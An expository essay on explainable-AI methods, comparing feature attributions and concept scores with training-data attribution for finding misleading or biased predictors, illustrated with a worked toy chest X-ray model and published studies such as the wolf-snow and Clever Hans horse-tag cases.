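# Explaining predictions by the training data or by the model: which helps users find misleading or biased predictors

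## The two kinds of explanation and the faults they are meant to expose

A machine-learning model finds regularities in past examples, its training data, and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Few modern models come with a readable account of how they arrive at a prediction. Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods that supply one, usually after training. People want explanations partly because a model can be accurate for a bad reason. It may depend on something that accompanied the right answer in the training data by accident, or on something that leads it to treat one group of people worse than another. Such a model can still score well in testing, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data.

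Chest X-rays provide a well-documented case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The gap was so wide that ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A network could also recognise the hospital system in more than 99.9% of images from these two sources, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems,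 but 0.815 on images from a third.

The researchers then resampled the data so that only the pneumonia rates differed between the two systems. When the rates were equal, the network scored about the same on the third system as on the first two (0.732 against 0.739). When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on the two systems it was trained on and fell to 0.641 on the third.

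The problem persists. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found signs that a newer medical model, trained on images and written reports together, picks up on chest drains and scanner differences. Their evidence is indirect, and some of the labels recording who had a drain were wrong.

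### Showing the data or showing the model

A *model-centric* explanation shows what the trained model relies on. The most common form is *feature attribution*, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the prediction. For images, software draws these scores as a heatmap. A *concept score* measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as "stripes". Decision rules, such as "if glucose is above this level, predict diabetes", are also model-centric explanations.

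A *data-centric* explanation shows the data. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) explored the idea as a way to describe a system's training data to its users. The label now covers summaries of a dataset, similar past cases, *influential examples* (training examples whose removal would noticeably change a given prediction) and *slices* (groups of data points with something in common, shown with the model's error rate for each group). A *hybrid explanation* combines data-centric and model-centric displays.

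*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), a study of healthcare experts, divides explanations in much the same way. It describes model-centric methods as estimating the importance of a model's "parameters and hyper-parameters", its internal numbers and settings, but its main example, a popular attribution method called SHAP, scores the inputs. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) keeps the same division. The boundary is a little blurred in practice, because identifying influential examples or computing the error rate on a slice of the data requires a model. These explanations still count as data-centric because the user ends up looking at cases.

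Explanations also differ in scope. As *Beyond Technocratic XAI (2025)* puts the distinction, local methods explain individual predictions and global methods aim to explain a model's behaviour across many inputs. The two distinctions cross:

| | Local: one prediction | Global: the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric | Heatmap for one image | Average importance of each input; decision rules |
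| Data-centric | Influential examples; similar cases | Dataset summary; error rates by slice |

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that feature attributions were the most frequent kind of explanation. Most were local, meaning they explained single predictions. Users may miss a fault that runs through the whole model if they see only local explanations, because the fault may look unremarkable in any one case.

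### Two meanings of "predictor"

Medical researchers use "predictor" to mean an input. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, defines it as a characteristic of an individual or group, such as age, blood pressure or country, and lists "feature", "independent variable" and "covariate" as synonyms. Elsewhere the word means the model itself. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), an influential paper on fairness, sets out when "a predictor" satisfies its criterion, and *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a predictor as a function from an input to a target. A "biased predictor" could therefore be an unfair model or an unfair input. The *EXMOS* paper means inputs when it argues that identifying "potentially misleading and biased predictors"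 takes domain knowledge. From here on, *predictor* means an input variable, or a visible cue in the input, from which a model makes its prediction, and *the model* means the whole system.

A *misleading predictor* goes with the label (the recorded right answer) in the training data but has no real connection to the outcome. The association between the two is a *spurious correlation*. Tanaka and colleagues give a formal version. They split the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the outcome that the core part lacks:

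P(outcome | core, spurious) ≠ P(outcome | core).

Once the model is used elsewhere, the two sides are equal, and a model that relies on the spurious part has no basis for its predictions.

A *biased predictor* leads a model to treat groups of people differently without justification. It may be a protected attribute such as race or sex, or a *proxy* that stands in for such an attribute because the two are correlated, as a postcode can for race. Some predictors are both misleading and biased, but a scanner artefact may mislead without harming any particular group, and a proxy may predict the outcome well.

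### A small X-ray model

In a toy version of the hospital problem, a training set holds 100 chest X-rays, 50 from patients with pneumonia and 50 from healthy patients. A hospital tag appears in the corner of 45 of the sick patients' images and 5 of the healthy patients' images. A lung opacity, a cloudy patch that is a real sign of the disease, appears in 40 of the sick patients' images and 10 of the healthy patients' images. Within each class, the tag and the opacity are independent.

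The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats predictors as independent within each class and adds up the evidence from each. It measures evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of pneumonia and the probability of no pneumonia. The classes are equally large, so the starting value is zero. A tag is nine times as common among the sick (90% against 10%), so its presence adds ln 9 = 2.20 and its absence subtracts the same amount. An opacity is four times as common (80% against 20%), so it adds or subtracts ln 4 = 1.39. This yields four kinds of patient:

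| Tag | Lungs | Sick | Healthy | Log-odds | Chance of pneumonia | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Opacity | 36 | 1 | +3.58 | 97% | Pneumonia |
| Yes | Clear | 9 | 4 | +0.81 | 69% | Pneumonia |
| No | Opacity | 4 | 9 | −0.81 | 31% | Healthy |
| No | Clear | 1 | 36 | −3.58 | 3% | Healthy |

The opacity changes the predicted probability but can never outweigh the tag, so the tag alone determines the label. The model classifies 90 of the 100 patients correctly. A model that used only the opacity would classify 80 correctly, so anyone choosing between the two on test accuracy would pick the one that uses the tag. At a hospital that uses no tags, however, the log-odds can never rise above −0.81, so the model would label every patient healthy, including those with pneumonia.

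The tag fits the formal definition of a spurious predictor. In the training data, 80% of patients with an opacity have pneumonia, compared with 97% of those who also have a tag.

### Three detection tasks

Studies of explanations often run together three things a user might manage to do with such a model.

A user might notice that one prediction is wrong. For example, the model gives a 69% chance of pneumonia to a healthy patient whose X-ray has a tag and shows clear lungs. A radiologist who examines the lungs may well reject that prediction without considering the tag, and the error may look like bad luck.

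Noticing that the model relies on a misleading predictor is different, because it concerns a pattern across cases, most of which the model gets right. It is also probably harder for a *blinded user*, who has not been told which misleading predictor might be present, than for someone told to check the tag. A user who notices the reliance still does not know which predictions are wrong. Suppose a radiologist discovers that the model relies on the tag and overrules it whenever the tag and the lungs disagree. On the 100 training patients, this corrects 8 errors and introduces 18 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. The radiologist has understood the fault correctly, and the policy would prevent the model from failing at a hospital without tags, but the explanation would appear harmful in a study that scored only case-by-case accuracy on familiar data.

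To judge that a predictor is unfair, a user also has to know whom it affects and have a view about which differences in treatment are justified. Suppose the tagged hospital serves mostly Black patients. The tag is then a proxy for race, and healthy Black patients will receive false diagnoses of pneumonia more often than healthy white patients. An attribution of +2.20 for the tag does not show this to a user who doesn't know who attends the hospital. A person can also judge a model unfair without finding the predictor responsible. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* defines a criterion called equalized odds, which requires that the model's predictions not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. An auditor can check that from the outputs alone.

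The published results give some support to the separation. Rong and colleagues sorted studies of undesired model behaviour by what participants had to detect. Detection of wrong decisions was high in one study, about 50% in another and low in a third. Detection of bias in the features a model used was around half or somewhat better. Some groups of participants reached a clear judgement about perceived unfairness, while others reached no consensus. These studies used different models and tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank the tasks by difficulty. One study in the review allows a more direct comparison because it gave participants two of the tasks. Heatmaps helped them detect a bias but did not help them predict when the model would fail.

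### What a model could learn and what it did learn

The table of counts above is already a data-centric explanation. It shows that a model could gain a great deal of accuracy from the tag, but not that any particular model does. If the developers had cropped the corners off the images before training, the hospital's records would still yield the same table, but the resulting model could not use the tag. An association in the data therefore does not establish that a model relies on a predictor, meaning that the model's predictions would change if only the predictor changed.

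Even without cropping, models trained on the same data can rely on its predictors to different degrees. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used artificial datasets with two predictors, one of them less informative about the label but easier to extract from the input. Linear models weighted the two roughly as a statistically optimal classifier would. Networks with just one hidden layer of nonlinear units relied more on the easier predictor, and deeper networks relied on it more still. The strength of a correlation in the training set is therefore a poor guide to how much a given network depends on it.

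Models of similar accuracy can differ in the same way, as *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) also stresses. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four inputs and trained five types of model on them, all with low error. The SHAP value for credit history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 across the models, while the true value was 31.25. Whether missed payments or credit utilisation mattered more also varied by model. Some of these differences may come from the attribution method, but a description of the data would have been identical for all five models.

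People can also mistake an association inside a model for evidence that its predictions rely on that association. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found an attention head, a component that controls which parts of an image feed into later calculations, that concentrated on text in the corner of 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled this head in a diagnostic model, 4.9% of predictions changed on those images and 5.2% on the rest. They infer that other components carry the same signal. That may be right, but the result is equally consistent with a model that registers the text without using it for diagnosis, and the head already behaved this way in a model trained on ordinary photographs. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports a similar gap between association and reliance for surnames, a potentially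 biased predictor. Across eight language models, the strength of the association between certain surnames and elite status correlated only weakly (r = 0.20) with the surnames' effect on decisions about otherwise identical profiles, though the small number of models makes that estimate imprecise.

Model-centric explanations are meant to measure a model's reliance on a predictor directly, but they do not always succeed. SHAP scores a predictor by comparing the model's output when the predictor's value is known with its output when the value is missing, and the missing value has to be filled in. *RelShap (2026)* describes a choice between staying "true to the model", by filling in values without regard to dependencies between predictors, and staying "true to the data", by respecting those dependencies. Suppose a model outputs 1 for an opacity and 0 for clear lungs, and ignores the tag. In the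 training set, 74% of tagged images show an opacity, against 50% of all images. For a tagged patient with an opacity, the model's output is 0.50 above its average. A method that respects the dependency attributes 0.12 of that difference to the tag, although removing the tag would not change the output. A method that disregards the dependency attributes none of it to the tag.

Even an explanation that showed exactly how a model relies on the hospital tag would not establish whether the tag is misleading. Li distinguishes explanations of a fitted model, of the training sample, of the wider population and of the causal mechanism, each needing stronger support than the one before. The training data show what a model could have learned, and a model-centric explanation is meant to show what it did learn. The claim that a hospital tag has no bearing on pneumonia concerns the causal mechanism, and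 the user has to supply that knowledge.

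## The case for showing what the model relies on

Defenders of model-centric explanations argue that only examining the trained model can show which of the many associations in its training data it uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made this argument with a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome in both the training and the validation data. They thought the problem would be very hard to spot from the records and predictions, but an explanation would list the patient ID among the reasons for a prediction.

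Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of online forum posts. A classifier separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by relying on words from message headers, such as "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class. Removing many such words lowered accuracy on held-out posts to 88.6% but raised it from 57.3% to 69.0% on web pages about the same subjects. Crowd workers who saw explanations for a handful of posts were good at picking the classifier that would do better in the real world, although it had lower test accuracy. No group in the experiment saw the posts without explanations. Their evidence that raw data is not enough came from an earlier study, whose participants had looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this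 collection without noticing the problem.

### Four ways to measure reliance

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the predictors and the payoff is the model's output. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the predictors in a set S have known values. The score for predictor i is the average change in v when i's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the values could become known:

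φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other predictors, and n is the number of predictors. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The scores for one case add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive scoring rule has both this property and two others. One of those two is that a predictor's score never falls when the model changes so that the predictor contributes more.

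The toy X-ray model has two predictors, so their values can be revealed in two orders. For the healthy patient whose X-ray has a tag and shows clear lungs, the expected log-odds are zero before either value is known, because half of the images have a tag and half have an opacity. If the tag comes first, it raises the log-odds to +2.20, and the clear lungs then lower them to +0.81. If the lungs come first, they lower the log-odds to −1.39, and the tag then raises them by 2.20 to +0.81. The tag therefore scores +2.20 and the lungs score −1.39. These scores show a radiologist that the medical evidence favoured the right answer but the tag outweighed it. The calculation is this simple only because the model adds up its evidence. With many predictors there are too many sets to calculate, so software estimates the scores from a sample.

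LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For an image, the software works as follows:

1. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. It greys out random selections of patches and records the model's prediction for each altered copy.
3. It fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and using only a few patches.
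4. It shows the user the patches with the largest weights.

For the same healthy patient, greying out the tag would cut the predicted chance of pneumonia from 69% to 3%, so the tag would get a large weight. If the model treats a grey patch as free of opacity, greying out the clear lungs would change nothing, so they would score about zero, whereas SHAP gives them −1.39.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses gradient heatmaps to show how much an image-recognition network's score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. The heatmap plots the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. The maps tend to be noisy (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a popular successor, uses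 a late layer of the network, where each of many "feature maps" records where in the image some pattern occurs. It averages the gradients for each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap of the regions that support the class.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, replaced pixels with concepts that the user chooses. Their method is called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To test the hospital tag, a user would collect some images that show tags and some random images. The software runs both groups through the network, records the internal values at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector, v. For each pneumonia image, the software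 then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the pneumonia score h:

S = ∇h · v

The TCAV score is the fraction of pneumonia images for which S is positive. Even a meaningless set of images produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5. In the toy X-ray model, the tag and the opacity would both score 1 because each raises the pneumonia score in every image. The basic score depends only on the direction of each effect, not its size. Kim and colleagues also offer a relative version that contrasts two concepts.

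### Early finds

The LIME paper also contains the field's best-known example of a misleading predictor. To test whether people would notice a fault, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a large change, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, and almost half of the students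 had already thought of snow.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps to find bias in a classifier trained to distinguish doctors from nurses. The heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In its training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heatmaps to find that an image classifier relied on a source tag to recognise horses, a fault that nobody had introduced deliberately. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. The researchers compared two accurate classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 images, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the pixels. When a neural network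 recognised a horse, the heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider. For an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse images had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's prediction and barely affected the network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

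This is probably the best evidence for the model-centric case, because both models had learned from the same benchmark and only one of them depended on the tag. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the network had also learned from other images beforehand.)

Kim and colleagues showed that a model can also ignore a misleading predictor in its training data. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. Even when every caption was correct, the network relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs, which the researchers confirmed by testing it on pictures without captions. Someone who had only the training data would have had good reason to suspect the caption. The TCAV scores matched the network's behaviour. Fifty crowd workers who used heatmaps to judge whether the picture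 or the caption mattered more were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. No group of workers saw the TCAV scores, however, so we don't know whether people would have interpreted those any better.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is also slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can review a model's main strategies instead of thousands of images. It identified four strategies for recognising horses, two of which used the source tag. It also revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make a picture square, a fault the researchers had missed when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

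Later findings suggest that such faults are common. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used heatmaps and computer-generated images to examine the COVID-19 models that lost half of their performance at other hospitals, and found that the models classified most X-rays by regions outside the lungs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used related methods and found that similar faults are widespread in models that learn without labels, including foundation models, which developers build many other systems on.

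### When the evidence is an absence

Four of the sick patients in the X-ray example have an opacity but no tag, and the model labels all four healthy. A table of SHAP scores explains this error as well as it explains the false alarm:

| Patient | Score for tag | Score for lungs | Log-odds | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy: tag, clear lungs | +2.20 | −1.39 | +0.81 | Pneumonia |
| Sick: no tag, opacity | −2.20 | +1.39 | −0.81 | Healthy |

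The table can give the missing tag a score of −2.20 because it has a row or column for the tag whether or not one is present. When the tag is missing, a heatmap has no tag pixels to highlight. At best it might colour an empty corner, which would mean little to a user who had never seen a tag there. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested heatmaps on models that could be accurate only by relying on a visible alteration to the image, such as a watermark, and found that the heatmaps often detected the watermark's presence better than its absence. Some methods also discard information the user would need. Grad-CAM sets negative evidence to zero, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the absolute values in a gradient heatmap hide whether a pixel counts for or against a class.

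As a partial remedy, *What is Missing?* (2026) suggests computing the scores for one class on images of another class that contain the absent cue. In the X-ray case, a user would compute the scores for "healthy" on images of pneumonia patients, where the tag would show up as strong evidence against "healthy". The paper warns that attributions are noisy, so a negative score alone does not prove that a model treats the absence of something as evidence.

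Heatmaps are also poor at explaining predictions based on properties of a whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME's patches could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is not in any particular patch. In a user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), heatmaps led participants to notice the highlighted features, and the researchers suspected that the heatmaps also led people to give less weight to general attributes of the image. TCAV could handle the sepia example, since a set of sepia photographs can define the concept, but the user would have to think of testing for it.

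### Do attributions track unfair treatment?

The largest quantitative test of a biased predictor covered here concerns words that identify people's race, gender or religion. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied language models that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They swapped the identity words in each comment for those of another group and measured how much the predicted probability changed, which they call *individual unfairness*. They then checked whether identity words received larger attribution scores in comments with greater individual unfairness.

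The answer depended heavily on the method. These are some of the correlations for race, for BERT, an older language model, and Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025:

| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (remove the word and measure the size of the change) | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |

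The two gradient rows differ only in how they combine the many numbers that represent a word. In an average, positive and negative values can cancel out. Wang and colleagues concluded that the better methods can detect biased predictions, and they found similar patterns for other models and a second dataset. In a small trial, people rated how much each of 48 predictions appeared to depend on racial bias. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw occlusion scores, and −0.08 when they saw scores from one of the gradient methods.

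Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues used the average attribution to identity words to rank the original models and versions adjusted to reduce bias. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on a validation set, which ranked the candidates perfectly for the larger language models. They suggest that bias-reduction techniques change the attributions, so scores are comparable only within a single model.

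The success at detection also needs some qualification. Removing a word is much like swapping it, so occlusion was bound to agree with individual unfairness to some extent. An auditor who already has a list of identity words could also skip the attributions and run the swap test. In favour of attributions, Wang and colleagues found that a handful of pronouns worked almost as well for detecting gender bias as a list of 222 words per gender. They also considered whether a developer could train a model to show low attributions for sensitive words while remaining biased. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods based on overall size still worked on models trained to reduce those attributions, but methods based on attention (the weights a language model gives to different words) got much worse. That training was meant to make the models fairer, though, so a developer who set out to deceive an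 auditor might be better at hiding bias.

### Preferences of the methods themselves

Some disagreements between methods reflect a choice, not an error. The SHAP scores above are true to the model. Scores true to the data would be +3.06 for the healthy patient's tag and −2.25 for the clear lungs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither kind is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. Scores true to the model seem better for finding a model's faults because, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, they give credit only to predictors that the model uses.

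Other disagreements are harder to defend. For *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on strings of 20 tokens with random labels. Some strings consisted only of commas and full stops. Since no token carried any information about the label, attribution methods should have given every position the highest score equally often. All six methods tested showed systematic patterns instead. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the strongest possible), plain gradients scored 0.66 for position on ModernBERT with the comma strings, while LIME scored 0.07. Plain gradients also had a strong preference for particular tokens (0.56) when the strings contained many different punctuation marks. With a model trained on a real task, a user could easily mistake such a preference for reliance on a predictor.

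Part of the pattern may come from the models, as Kamp and colleagues recognise, but some of it must come from the methods, because they disagreed about the same models. The problem may be smaller when a model has learned its task. In a second experiment, the models learned to detect statements about causes almost perfectly, and the position preferences for ModernBERT were mostly low, although SHAP still reached 0.11. That experiment counted three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions, so the figures are not directly comparable. A more practical defence is to run several methods and distrust the one that disagrees with the rest. In all six random-label comparisons, the method that differed most from the others on position was also the most biased.

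However, agreement between methods does not guarantee that they are right. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) used datasets built from logical rules, where the information needed for each answer is known, and none of the methods it analysed captured all of that information in every scenario. Concept scores also have weaknesses. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a concept vector can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with other concepts, or dependent on where in the image the concept appears. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the usual way of fitting the vector can produce arbitrary scores even when the model is insensitive to the concept, and proposes an alternative.

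The most general answer to these problems is to treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it. After seeing the heatmap, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from horse pictures and added it to a picture of a car. The predictions changed, which established that the model relied on the tag, regardless of any flaws in the heatmap. The same test could also reveal when a method highlights something the model does not use. But the test only works if someone can tell from the highlighted pixels what to remove.

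## The case for showing the training examples behind a prediction

A heatmap may show that a model relies on a hospital tag, but not how the model learned to rely on it. The model learned this from particular training X-rays, which the hospital may still have on file. *Training data attribution* methods estimate which training examples are responsible for a prediction. Defenders of example-based explanations argue that a user who sees those X-rays can recognise the fault and start to correct it, and that people reason more easily from cases than from scores.

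The best-known example of this argument is in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deliberately removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so that three of the remaining four had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The model was a logistic regression, which has one readable coefficient per input, but the coefficients did not reveal the fault because 14 of the 127 inputs had a larger coefficient than the one that recorded whether a patient was a child. Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and calculated how much each training example had influenced the prediction.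 The four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

The test was favourable because the fault lay in only four examples and the researchers knew what they had planted. They also compared influence with the coefficients of the whole model rather than with a feature attribution for the misclassified child, which might have pointed to the same input. Still, the list of influential patients showed that the model's predictions for children depended on four cases, which a heatmap or a table of scores would not have shown.

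To fix a model's failures on minority groups, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, look for the training examples that drive those failures and delete them. Their method removes only a small number of examples, whereas balancing the groups can mean discarding much of the dataset. Many current models are trained in several stages. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a model would behave if one stage had not happened. These estimates can identify the stage associated with a spurious correlation, both in image classifiers and in models that detect toxic text.

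### Finding the responsible examples

The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. The developer deletes one training example, trains the model again and sees how much the prediction changes. Repeating this for each patient in a training set of 20,000 means training 20,000 more models, so researchers look for ways to estimate the result.

Koh and Liang adapted *influence functions*, a technique from statistics. Instead of deleting a training example z, they calculate what would happen to the loss on a test case if training gave z very slightly more weight:

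I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- L is the loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction departs from the right answer, and θ̂ stands for the trained model's parameters.
- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which measures how hard that example pulls on each parameter. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and therefore little influence.
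- ∇L(z_test, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on the test case, which measures how much the test case would be affected by a change in each parameter.
- H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how firmly the training set as a whole holds the parameters in place. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives more weight to changes that the other examples do little to resist.

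Deleting z from a set of n training examples changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated effect on the test loss is −I/n. If this estimate is positive, the example was helping the model get the test case right. For a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang approximate the product they need without writing out the matrix.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the training process instead. Training changes the parameters in many small steps, and a step that reduces the loss on one training example may also raise or lower the loss on the test case. Their method, TracIn, adds up those side effects over all the steps that used a given example. In the ideal version, the totals for all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the test loss between the start and end of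 training. The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save along the way:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z_test, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the training step size at that point. The product of the two gradients is positive when a step that improves the model on z also improves it on the test case. This version needs no Hessian, but it loses some accuracy. The ideal version assumes that training uses one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that using only selected checkpoints may also make the estimates less accurate.

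The two methods also treat near copies differently. If a training set contains several almost identical examples, deleting one will probably change nothing, because the rest have the same effect. Influence functions estimate the effect of deleting an example, so they can give every copy a low score even when the copies together strongly affect the prediction. TracIn scores each copy by the training steps in which the model used it.

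A third approach is to look up the test case's *nearest neighbours*, the training examples most similar to it in either their raw pixels or the model's internal values. Some guides, such as quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, count comparing internal values as training data attribution. But a similar example is not necessarily influential. Koh and Liang point out that raw distance ignores how badly the model fits an example and how much the other examples constrain the model. They trained two classifiers on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, then chose a test photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. For the simpler classifier, nearby fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly hurt it. For the neural network, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that looked nothing like the fish.

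The claim that people reason easily from cases is harder to defend when the training examples that influenced a prediction don't resemble the input. A photograph of a dog may have had a large effect on a prediction about a fish, and most users would not know what to conclude from it. They would find a photograph of a similar fish more intuitive as an explanation, but it may have had no effect on the prediction.

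### The X-ray example by leave-one-out

The toy X-ray model is small enough to retrain exactly. It gives a 69.2% chance of pneumonia to a healthy patient whose X-ray has a tag and shows clear lungs. Suppose that this patient is not in the training set. Deleting one of the nine sick patients who also have a tag and clear lungs leaves 49 sick patients, 44 of them with tags and 9 with clear lungs. The odds of pneumonia for the healthy patient become

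(49/50) × (44/49 ÷ 5/50) × (9/49 ÷ 40/50) = 2.02,

which is a chance of 66.9%. The same calculation for every kind of training example gives:

| Example deleted | Number in training set | New chance of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Sick: tag, clear lungs | 9 | 66.9% |
| Sick: no tag, clear lungs | 1 | 67.4% |
| Healthy: no tag, opacity | 9 | 68.8% |
| Sick: tag, opacity | 36 | 69.2% |
| Healthy: no tag, clear lungs | 36 | 69.3% |
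| Sick: no tag, opacity | 4 | 69.7% |
| Healthy: tag, opacity | 1 | 73.4% |
| Healthy: tag, clear lungs | 4 | 73.9% |

The ten training examples that most support the prediction are the ten pneumonia patients with clear lungs. Nine of them carry the tag, but a user could still miss it, because nine in ten of all the pneumonia patients carry it. The clear lungs do stand out, since only a fifth of the pneumonia patients have them. A radiologist who sees ten pneumonia cases with clear lungs will probably suspect that the labels are wrong.

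Every label in this example is correct, and acting on the suspicion would make the model worse. If the radiologist has the nine tagged cases deleted, the evidence the model takes from the tag hardly changes, from +2.20 to +2.17, and at a hospital without tags the model would still label every patient healthy. The deletion would appear to work, since the healthy patient's chance of pneumonia drops from 69% to 18%. That drop occurs because only one of the 41 remaining sick patients has clear lungs, so the model now treats clear lungs as very strong evidence against pneumonia.

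The examples that oppose the prediction are more revealing. The five strongest are the five healthy patients with tags, although only one healthy patient in ten has a tag. Each has more influence than any supporting example because the model has so few healthy patients with tags to learn from. Users would be more likely to notice the tag if they saw these five beside the supporting cases than if they saw the supporting cases alone.

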